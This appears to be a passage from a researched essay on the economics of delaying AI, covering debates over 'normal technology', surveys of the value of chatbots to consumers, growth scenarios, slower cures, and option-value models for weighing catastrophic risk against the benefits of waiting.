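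Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues more simply that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so governments should pay more attention to how people use it than to how quickly it improves. Electricity is a partial precedent. The consultant Brian Williamson, writing for the think tank CEPA, notes that governments regulated particular uses of steam and electricity, such as railways, after seeing the dangers. Wang and colleagues also favour regulating uses, because rules for a general-purpose model tend to rely on crude measures such as training compute.

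Waiting to see the dangers before acting worked badly with asbestos, and it would not work at all for an irreversible disaster. Rules for particular uses also do little about hazards that arise while a company is still developing or testing a model.

If organisations take years to absorb each new model, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, holding back the next one for a year forgoes less benefit than its abilities suggest. In medicine, for example, they note that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They accept that slowing change can allow time to shape a technology's effects, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. To manage AI's risks, they mainly want to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

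Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's critics expect AI to progress much faster than the two of them do. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years, and will eventually be able to overcome the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. If so, waiting would forgo far larger benefits, and avoid far larger risks, than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 online essay, suggests that their argument is popular because people want it to be true.

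In a July speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepted that the framework might stop working after a sudden change such as self-improvement, but he doubted that any single laboratory breakthrough would put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues add that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. This evidence covers one moment in a fast-moving field, and Kapoor and colleagues also say that AI has made rapid progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check.

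Their guide also repeats the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems statistically tied on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question.

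Some people reject the label without expecting superintelligence. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far harder to understand than electricity or the internet. If that is right, estimates of its benefits and risks should have wider margins of error than estimates for earlier technologies.

### Who gains and who pays

The makers of a general-purpose technology may keep only a small part of its value. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the $8 billion of capital in American railroads returned 48 percent to the country in 1890, or about $3.8 billion. The railroads kept 7 percent of that, or about $270 million. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that makers who can't collect the full value of their inventions will invest too little, which is a reason to be careful about restricting them further. But makers also don't always pay for the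 harm they cause, so they may invest too much in hazardous versions.

Users are also much harder to organise than producers, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in his 1965 work on interest groups. Suppose a restriction on AI costs 100 million users 20 dollars a year each and five companies 200 million dollars each. The users lose 2 billion dollars in total and the companies 1 billion. But the companies will send lawyers to the hearings because each has so much at stake, while hardly any user will write a letter over 20 dollars.

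The companies will often speak up for their customers, since the restriction hurts both, but they also have a reason to exaggerate the harm to customers. When a rival sells a safer product that works nearly as well, customers lose little from a restriction, while the original producer may lose its business. The makers of leaded petrol, for example, had far more to lose from a ban than drivers did. The people a product harms are usually as scattered as its users, and some of them never use it.

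Workers may gain or lose more than either group. If an AI agent that costs 10,000 a year replaces a worker who was paid 50,000, the employer saves 40,000 a year. If the worker finds another job at 45,000, the worker loses 5,000 and the two together are 35,000 better off. If the worker never finds another job, the two together are 10,000 worse off. Counting only the agent's value to the employer gives 40,000 in both cases.

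The size of this effect depends partly on what developers choose to build. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that too much research aims to replace workers and too little to help them do more. Aguirre expects large job losses over a period of years even under his proposal, and suggests sharing the gains through partial public ownership of AI companies or payments to the people whose data trained the models.

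A company can tell a regulator roughly how much revenue it would lose under a restriction. Its users have no comparable figure for their own losses, particularly if they pay nothing for the product, so economists have to measure those losses in other ways.

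## How much are today's AI tools worth to their users?

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American users got about $172 billion a year of value from AI chatbots in early 2026, on top of what they paid for them. The figure comes from asking roughly 1,900 people whether they would give up every AI tool for a month in exchange for money. It is the most direct estimate so far of what consumers would lose if the chatbots disappeared, but it depends heavily on a few people who turned down very large offers.

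### Why GDP misses free goods

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of the size of an economy, counts goods and services at their market price. About three-quarters of the chatbot users in the survey had no paid subscription, and a free service adds nothing to household consumption in GDP, however useful people find it. The advertising that funds many free services does count toward GDP, but advertisers pay based on how many people see an advertisement, which has little to do with how much those people would miss the service.

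GDP can even fall when people become better off, if a free good replaces one they used to buy. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of phone cameras. Suppose a million people each buy a camera for 200 and a phone for 300, and some years later buy only a phone, still for 300, that takes equally good photographs. Their spending and GDP both fall by 200 million, although they can do everything they could before and have kept the money they saved. Statisticians can correct for this by adjusting prices for quality, but those in the US began doing so for smartphones only in 2018.

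The researchers propose a companion measure to GDP called GDP-B (the B is for benefits), which adds an estimate of what new and free goods are worth to consumers. They tested it on Facebook in 2016 and 2017. Each of 2,885 American users chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $1,000. The researchers carried out the choices of one participant in every 200, and checked remotely that those who had agreed to quit stayed off the site. The median user needed $42.17 to give it up for the month. Counting Facebook would have raised measured American economic growth between 2003 and 2017 by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year.

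Hausman could estimate the value of mobile phones from market data because monthly bills varied among cities. Most people pay nothing for AI, so economists have to ask them how much it is worth to them.

### One offer, one answer

In March 2026 the researchers recruited 2,000 adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. All of them had used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other material on request. The researchers kept 1,908 people after checking the data. They asked each person a single question, which was whether they would give up access to all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. A computer drew the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

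Someone who accepts $50 reveals only that a month of AI is worth less than $50 to them. But chance alone decided who saw which offer, so the seven groups should be much alike, and the share who refused in each group traces out a demand curve. The researchers fitted a standard curve called a logit to the answers. It can be written as

*share who refuse an offer of p* = 1 / (1 + (*p* / *m*)^β)

where *m* is the median valuation, the offer that half of users would refuse, and β measures how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The published median is $11.48 and the published average is $124.50, which together imply a β of about 0.41. The curve then looks like this:

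| Offer for one month without AI | Share of users who would refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The average valuation is the area under this curve. If 29 percent of users would refuse $100, the hundredth dollar adds 29 cents to the average, and the two-hundredth adds 24 cents. Adding up the dollars from the first to the five-hundredth gives $124.50. The researchers then multiplied this by the number of American users, which they put at 56 percent of adults aged 18 to 64, and by twelve months:

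$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

The same calculation for July 2025, with an average of $98 and 98.78 million users, gives $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from existing users valuing AI more, $19 billion from new users at the old valuation, and the rest from new users valuing AI above the old valuation.

Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, gives an updated total of $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the number of users must have grown by more than 6 percent to produce the increase. The most likely explanation for the fall is that people who started using AI later have less use for it than people who started earlier, though a change this small could also be chance. The fall is still a little surprising, since the models improved during those months.

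### A few very large valuations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12 percent of the people offered $500 refused it. Nobody knows what these people would have accepted, so the calculation counts each of them at $500. Together they contribute $60 to the average, nearly half of it. About 270 people must have seen the $500 offer, so roughly 33 refusals account for some $83 billion of the annual total. The fitted curve gives this group even more weight because it predicts that 18 percent would refuse, so it is probably too high at that end.

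Stopping at $500 makes the estimate conservative, as the researchers point out, but the total also depends on where they stopped. If the highest offer on the same curve had been $200, the average would be about $65 and the total $89 billion. If they had followed the curve up to $1,000, the average would be about $200 and the total roughly $280 billion.

In the Facebook study, where more than a fifth of users turned down even $1,000, the researchers used medians to limit the influence of extreme answers. The same method would put the total for AI at $11.48 × 115.33 million × 12, or about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the published figure. Estimating the total loss does require the average, because a programmer who would really suffer without AI counts as much as anyone else. But the average is a poor guide to ordinary users, more than a quarter of whom, on the fitted curve, would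 give up AI for a month for $1.

The median user's $11.48 a month is about $138 a year. MIT Sloan reported in 2019 that the median user would need $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps. Those figures come from an earlier survey, and people may find a year without search engines hard to imagine. Still, the difference makes sense given the available substitutes. Some 83 percent of the AI users said they used the tools to look for information, and someone who loses a chatbot can still use a search engine, but there is very little to replace search engines themselves.

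Regular users would lose much more than infrequent users. Their median valuation was about $37 a month higher, and people who used AI for their jobs or for technical help such as programming also valued it more.

### Some problems with the arithmetic

The growth figures are less certain than the totals suggest. The paper gives the July 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another, so the typical user's valuation rose either a little more than threefold or fivefold by March 2026. The researchers also combined the July 2025 survey with a February 2025 adoption rate of 48 percent. By August, 55 percent of adults were using generative AI. Using that rate, the 2025 total would have been about $133 billion and the increase to March 2026 would have been 29 percent, compared with 48 percent on the published figures.

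An earlier total uses the same average. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put the consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024 at $97 billion. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* gives the calculation, which multiplies $98 a month by 82.3 million users and twelve months. Collis dates the survey to the end of 2024, but the 2026 paper gives $98 as the average for July 2025, so the two may be the same data. Either way, the difference between $97 billion and $116 billion comes entirely from a larger count of users, so it isn't evidence that people came to value AI more over that period.

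Multiplying the monthly value by twelve is also a guess. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month, presumably because they can put off some tasks for a month but not for a year. But their research on other digital goods found that people valued a year at about ten times a month. Multiplying by ten instead would make the 2026 total $144 billion. A longer restriction also gives people time to find other ways of doing things, as drivers and refrigerator makers did.

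### Would people really take the money?

Nobody in the AI survey gave up anything or got the money on offer, so respondents had little reason to think hard. Economists worry most that people overstate their valuations in such surveys, but according to Collis, people valued Facebook 3.5 times more highly when their choices had real consequences. Applying that ratio to AI would give about $600 billion a year, though there is no particular reason to think it carries over. People who depend on a social network to see their friends may discover how much they would miss only when the choice is real, which may not be true of people who ask a chatbot for recipes.

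A real-money version of the AI survey would be difficult to run. The researchers could see whether a Facebook user had logged in, but they could hardly check that a volunteer had avoided every chatbot, including those built into search engines and office software.

The respondents may also differ from other users. The researchers matched the sample to the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, but 56 percent of it had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national share. College education had no clear relation to how much people valued AI. Their valuations did vary with how often they used it, and people who take online surveys probably use AI more often than most.

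The result also depends on measuring the least people would accept to give AI up (willingness to accept) instead of the most they would pay to keep it (willingness to pay). Willingness to accept is usually higher, because income limits what people can pay and because people tend to dislike losing what they have. For example, a student who lives on $300 a month cannot pay $500 for a chatbot but can refuse $500 to stop using one.

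Economists generally use willingness to accept for things people already have. Facebook users already had free access, so *How much is social media worth?* used auctions in which people bid for the compensation they would need to quit, instead of asking what they would pay for access. The payment in such an auction depends on someone else's bid, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

Willingness to accept is therefore the better measure for a rule that withdrew today's chatbots. It is harder to defend for a model that a regulator stops before release, because nobody has that model yet and its future users would be choosing whether to buy it. Measured by willingness to pay, the same benefit could look considerably smaller just because regulators acted earlier.

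In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers for the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription that retails for $60. Parents who named more than a randomly drawn sum got the subscription, and the others got the money, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Even when the researchers described AI as widespread among other teenagers, the average parent would have paid no more than about half the retail price. The comparison with the chatbot survey is loose, because most of these families could already use a free version, but it suggests that people's enthusiasm for AI falls somewhat when they have to pay for it.

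### How much do the makers keep?

If the survey is roughly right, AI companies collect only a small part of the value they create. Collis and Brynjolfsson compared the $97 billion for 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI, so consumers got about 93 percent of the combined amount. The later paper cites an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025.

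That would fit the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that innovators in American business since the Second World War had kept only about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations, as NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains. Innovators capture about 7 percent at first, much the same share as the railroads, and that share shrinks over time.

The comparison is rough, and revenue is not profit. AI companies have spent enormous sums on building models, so they may have lost money so far. The 93 percent also depends on the average payment that users in the survey would have required to give up AI, $98 a month, but half of them would have done so for about $3 a month. At that valuation, consumers would have gained about $3 billion in 2024, less than half of the companies' revenue.

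Nordhaus's estimate still matters for precaution because it covers half a century of innovations and does not depend on people's opinions of chatbots. A regulator who only asked companies how much revenue a restriction would cost them would probably miss most of the loss.

### Products that users wish did not exist

The AI survey asked people to imagine giving up AI while everybody else kept it. For some products, this method badly mismeasures value. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that the usual measures of consumer surplus fail when a product harms people who don't use it, because those measures take everyone else's use as given.

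Their evidence comes from an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, which Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, summarise for policymakers. The students stated how much money they would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, or how much they would pay for it, and their answers could have real consequences. Their valuations changed with the number of other people who would also stop:

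| Who switches off for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | User needs $55 | User needs $47 |
| The user, while other participants are paid to stop too | User needs $39 | User needs $37 |
| All participants on campus, as valued by current users | User would pay $24 | User would pay $6 |
| All participants on campus, as valued by users and non-users together | Student would pay $43 | Student would pay $9 |

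In a standard survey, TikTok would appear to be worth $55 every four weeks to the average user. Yet that user would pay $24 to be rid of it if the other students lost it too. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A student who would be happiest if TikTok had never existed feels left out once classmates start using it, and eventually joins because staying out has become worse than using it. The most common reason such users gave for staying was the fear of missing out.

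The effect does not appear for every product. Only 5 percent of the students would have preferred a world without Maps, an app people don't miss out socially by not using. The result is not clear-cut even for TikTok. Sixty percent of its users put a negative value on keeping it on campus, but only 33 percent said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. College students are also among the heaviest users of social media, so the size of the effect among other people is unknown.

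AI used for schoolwork seems to work partly in this way. In the experiment with parents, Bursztyn and colleagues described situations in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the other teenagers in the state already used AI. Parents were willing to pay $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share. Between 20 and 80 percent, the amount they would pay rose by about $11, or more than 60 percent, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework*.

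The researchers also told about half of the parents about a field experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20 percent lower on a mathematics test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's reasoning, but they were willing to pay just as much as before. However, 57 percent of them would have preferred that no student could use AI, compared with 44 percent of the parents who heard only about its benefits.

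In further experiments, the researchers tested whether parents had instead taken wide use as a sign that AI was good. Parents who heard that more teenagers used AI did not rate its quality higher or become less supportive of a ban. Some parents who wanted a ban said they allowed AI at home so their child would not fall behind.

This is good evidence that parents feel pressure to buy, but weaker evidence that a ban would make families better off. No money depended on the parents' answers about a ban, unlike the students' answers about TikTok. Without the information about risks, most parents did not want a ban. Many parents may also have been thinking of tools that just give the answers. Other research suggests that AI tutors designed to guide students through a problem do little or no lasting harm to learning.

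It is unclear how far the trap extends to adults, since the chatbot survey did not ask whether people would like everyone to lose AI together. It probably matters for job applications, where a polished letter helps less once every applicant has one. Suppose AI is worth 50 to each of 100 applicants when the others have it, but only because it keeps them from falling behind. A survey would record a benefit of 5,000, but a rule that denied AI to all of them would leave them no worse off. Someone who uses a chatbot to understand a medical letter would be worse off under such a rule, because they gain nothing from other people going without.

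### What the survey leaves out

Almost half of the respondents used AI at work. Their answers may reflect the time and trouble it saves them, but hardly what it earns their employers. The estimate also leaves out AI companies' profits, any speeding up of scientific research, and the wider effects on economic growth, which economists forecast by other methods. The user count excludes people over 64, and respondents who thought only of chatbots may have forgotten the AI in their search engine or their bank's customer service. These omissions would all make the true loss larger than the estimate.

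Counting harms to other people would lower the estimate. The survey includes the value of AI to a student who uses it to write essays or a swindler who uses it to write convincing emails, but not the harm to the teacher or the victim. Losses to workers whose employers replace them with AI would also lower the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention addiction and the loss of expertise among the effects they did not try to value.

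The survey concerned the loss of every AI tool at once, which people value very differently from the loss of any one tool. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ noticeably in how much they valued AI. Among people who used AI equally often, those who used several tools did not value it more than those who used one. The researchers take this as a hint that most users can easily swap one tool for another. If so, a ban on a single company's chatbot would cost consumers only a small fraction of $172 billion.

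A ban on all of these AI tools would come closer to that figure. But most proposals would leave today's chatbots available, and the survey did not ask what a better chatbot would be worth.

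## How much growth, science and health would a delay postpone?

The survey of chatbot users measured the benefits people get from AI they already have. People hope for larger benefits from future models, which might speed up economic growth, take over much of scientific research and help cure diseases. If a government held those models back for a year or two, people could still have most of the benefits later, but some would die before then, and output would be lower in the meantime.

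### Starting a year late

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and grows at 2 percent without AI and 5 percent with it. If the faster growth starts at once, output is 105 after one year and 162.9 after ten. If it starts a year late, output is 102 after one year and 158.2 after ten. The gap is 2.9 percent both times, because the delayed economy grows just as fast but a year behind. More generally, if AI adds *g* percentage points to yearly growth and a delay lasts *D* years,

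*output lost each year, in percent* ≈ *g* × *D*

for as long as the faster growth lasts.

How long a delay would hold back output depends on what kind of invention AI turns out to be. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it, with inventions such as the dynamo and the microscope, which had longer-lasting effects. If AI is like the light bulb and its extra growth stops after ten years, the delayed economy catches up in year 11, having lost a total of about 29 percent of one year's output. If AI permanently speeds up invention, the delayed economy never catches up.

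The formula also assumes that a delay holds back everything about AI, including companies' adoption of existing models. If a rule stopped only the release of new models, companies would keep adopting existing ones and the loss would be smaller.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work out how different rates of AI progress would affect the American economy. The paper comes from the research institute of Anthropic, which sells AI, but they publish their assumptions and let readers change them. They don't say how likely each scenario is. The last row of the table applies the formula above to their growth rates, allowing for compounding.

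| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth in 2030 (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output lost in 2030 after a one-year delay | 0.4% | 3.3% | 12.5% |

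In an economy roughly the size of America's today, about $33 trillion, the loss would be about $130 billion a year in the modest scenario and $4 trillion in the extreme one. Hardly any of this loss overlaps with the $172 billion of consumer surplus in the chatbot survey, because GDP leaves out most of what people gain from free tools at home.

Lost GDP somewhat overstates what people would lose, since AI needs a lot of equipment that wears out. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56 percent more capital by 2030. At the 5 percent rate of wear that the researchers assume, replacing the part of this extra capital that wears out would take about 10 of the 32 percentage points of extra GDP.

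The loss would also fall unevenly. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. The total earnings of people in office and professional jobs are 31 percent lower, and 18 percent of them are unemployed. A year's delay would therefore spare them a year of losses, but investors would lose a great deal, as would builders and drivers, whose wages rise by a third. Governments could reduce this unevenness by sharing out the gains. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would fully compensate the office workers, but they know of no precedent for one that large in response to new technology.

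### Is double-digit growth likely?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth*, consider such growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that it isn't a forecast. If growth were 2 percent during a one-year delay, the delay would leave output 2 to 3 percent lower. They recommend thinking about levels instead of growth rates. At 4.7 percent a year, people would be twice as rich in 15 years, or 1.94 times as rich with a one-year delay.

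Moll and Imas don't doubt that AI is improving very fast. They doubt that the economy can keep up. For double-digit growth, they argue, five things must all happen:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI can make.
- There are enough buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy a lot of economic value.
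- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the parts of a job that machines can't speed up "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. If AI did 40 percent of a job instantly and the rest took as long as before, workers could finish at most 67 percent more jobs in the same time.

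The case for explosive growth is that AI might eventually leave no weak links. Today a company that keeps buying machines runs out of people to operate them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that if AI could broadly replace human labour, companies could build more workers as well as more machines, and growth could plausibly become ten times faster. For example, suppose 100 machines that need no workers produce output worth 50 machines a year. If their owners put 40 percent of that output into new machines, they add 20. If 5 old machines wear out, the stock grows by 15 percent a year, and output grows at the same rate.

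It's less clear how much automation this would take. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, a model by the research group Epoch AI reaches growth above 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. AI also affects 30 percent of tasks in Anthropic's extreme scenario (50 percent times 60 percent), where growth is 15 percent. So the two models predict fairly similar growth for the same amount of automation, and differ more on how soon that automation will come.

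Economists mostly expect extra growth from AI to come slowly, if at all. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* poll of American and European economists, nearly half were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise growth within ten years. Economists in another survey changed their answers substantially when told to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

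### What the statistics show so far

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published a much lower forecast, which people who doubt AI's economic importance still cite. He estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the calculation:

20% of the economy exposed to AI × 23% of that worth automating × 27% cost saving × 53.5% labour share = 0.66% over ten years

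The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into the same formula in the same year and got 6.8 percent. A one-year delay would cost 0.07 percent of output on Acemoglu's numbers and 0.7 percent on theirs.

Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects about 14 percent of tasks, that people use it for about 10 percent of that work, and that it cuts costs by roughly 30 to 45 percent where they use it. With a labour share of 60 percent, this gives a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.38 percent, around half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. The gain is calculated from estimated inputs, and the 10 percent is partly a judgement.

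Economists have found it hard to see the gain in the national statistics. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025, but within months this looked doubtful. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) of the Federal Reserve concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect was small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. In July, 冯 (2026) quoted two economists in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD accepted that AI had raised productivity in some fields, but he did not think it explained the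 national productivity growth of 2024 and 2025.

Furman expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent a year. If so, a one-year delay would cost about 1 percent of output. In November, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, still called the signs of an AI effect on productivity "debatable and not large".

Furman also estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, and that construction and the stock market boom together had raised it by about 0.6 percent. These figures measure the effect of spending money, not the benefits of using AI. Furman assumes that the United States imports about three-quarters of this investment. Because the economy was already near full employment, interest rates rose and discouraged other kinds of building. A delay that slowed data-centre construction would free some workers and money for other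 things, so the 0.3 percent shouldn't be added to the cost of the delay.

Experiments on single tasks show bigger effects. Imas reviews dozens of them in *What is the impact of AI on productivity*. An AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 14 to 15 percent more problems an hour. But in a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR, AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI programming tools have improved a lot since then, but the experiment is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates.

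Most companies have hardly begun to use AI, which is probably the main reason its large effects on single tasks don't yet show up in national productivity. Furman thinks only about one company in ten has worked out how to get a large gain from it. Others spend staff time learning to use it, which lowers their productivity at first. He expects productivity to rise even if the models never improve again, so much of that gain would still come if new models were delayed.

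### Faster cures

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. If that's right, a short delay could lead to millions more deaths, and formal models of the decision to wait include those deaths. But new treatments still need trials in patients, which often take longer than the research behind them.

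Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and then eight years of trials and official review, and AI makes only the laboratory work four times faster. Patients get the drug after nine years instead of twelve. If the AI arrives a year late, scientists will have done one year of the work without it and can finish the remaining three years' worth in nine months. Patients then get the drug after nine years and nine months. The one-year delay postpones the drug by only nine months because the scientists kept working. Drugs already in trials would not be delayed.

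Amodei responded to this objection in the essay, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only a little, and that regulators approve very effective ones much faster, as they did COVID-19 vaccines. He is right up to a point, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But even an excellent drug for preventing dementia needs a long trial, because researchers have to wait to see who develops dementia.

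Scientists already report that testing is holding them up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a normal working week, and they spent most of that time on more research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. They also reported choosing safer questions and spending a lot of time checking what AI produced.

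The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and the METR programmers' own estimates got even the direction of the effect wrong. Expectations are still weaker evidence. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that 98 percent of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All the scientists whose messages the study analysed had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and over half of the average scientist's requests were for help with reading and writing.

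In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted a study reporting that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more materials. According to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions* (2025), MIT announced the following May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Older arguments about how much AI speeds up science may rely on that paper, so their sources are worth checking.

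AI may also help individual scientists more than it helps science. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, found that researchers who use AI have more influence but that the range of topics scientists study narrows.

Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI raises the country's stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical experiments still limit research. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low because they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. The scenario also ends in 2030, when most drugs that AI helped discover in 2026 would still be in trials. The loss from a delay would be larger in the 2030s and 2040s.

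### Health benefits already arriving

Some of AI's health benefits have already been measured. Imas's review includes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to AI-assisted screening. In the AI group, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group.

That is about 1,400 extra cancers for every million women. If a country screening that many women adopted the system a year late, it would find those cancers later or not at all. A few of them would never have made anyone ill. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers found between screenings, which screening had presumably missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

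The researchers published their first results in 2023 and the full results in 2026. They had to wait for symptoms to appear in women whose cancers screening had missed, and no AI could have made that happen sooner. The system they tested also only reads breast X-rays, so a delay to new general-purpose models would not have kept it from patients.

### Why the largest forecasts carry the largest risks

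Forecasts of very fast growth nearly always assume AI that can replace people at most kinds of work and improve itself. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like* describes the extreme scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". In that scenario, AI does 90 percent of its work without a person taking part. People who worry about losing control of AI also fear these systems most.

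The growth figures assume that AI causes no catastrophe. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks, so their 32 percent is the gain if AI transforms the economy safely. Erdil and Besiroglu list problems with alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) among the reasons explosive growth might not happen.

Anyone weighing a delay should therefore take AI's benefits and risks from the same scenario. It is inconsistent to say that waiting a year would cost 12.5 percent of output while assuming that AI is no more dangerous than electricity, or to fear self-improving AI while putting the cost of waiting at 0.4 percent.

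The link between benefit and risk is not exact, since someone could use a fairly weak model to help make a weapon, and a breast-screening system does good with very little risk. But it affects how to interpret the average cost of a delay. If the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the expected cost of a one-year delay is about 2.5 percent of output, and half of that comes from the extreme scenario. Most of the risk of losing control of AI probably comes from that scenario too, and economists have the least evidence about it.

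## How much risk would justify waiting?

Whether to delay the technology depends on what would be lost by waiting, how likely the technology is to do serious harm, and what people would learn in the meantime. Economists and philosophers have built models that combine these factors, and their answers differ enormously. Under some assumptions it is worth accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction, while under slightly different ones it is best to stop at once.

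### Finding out first

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should let developers build on a wilderness. Nobody can restore the land once it is built on, but if it stays wild, people can still build later, when they may know more about what they would lose. Kaivanto describes the result as an extra cost of building early. This cost is the option value of waiting, and it exists only if the loss is irreversible and people expect to learn something.

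Suppose a technology yields 10 in each of two periods and has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss of 50. Waiting for one period reveals whether it is safe. Adopting it now is worth 20 − 50*p* on average. Waiting gives up the first 10, but people then adopt the technology only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *p*). Waiting is better when

10 × (1 − *p*) > 20 − 50*p*

which is true once *p* exceeds 25 percent. If nobody could learn anything, the choice would be between now and never, and adoption would pay up to a risk of 40 percent. So between 25 and 40 percent, the technology is worth having on average but still worth delaying. At 30 percent, adopting it now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 7.

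Now suppose people have a substitute worth 8 a period. If they wait, they get 8 in the first period, then 10 if the technology is safe and 8 if it isn't, or 18 − 2*p* on average. That is more than 20 − 50*p* once *p* exceeds about 4 percent. The possible harm is the same as before, but a regulator should now be willing to wait at a sixth of the risk, because waiting a period gives up 2 instead of 10.

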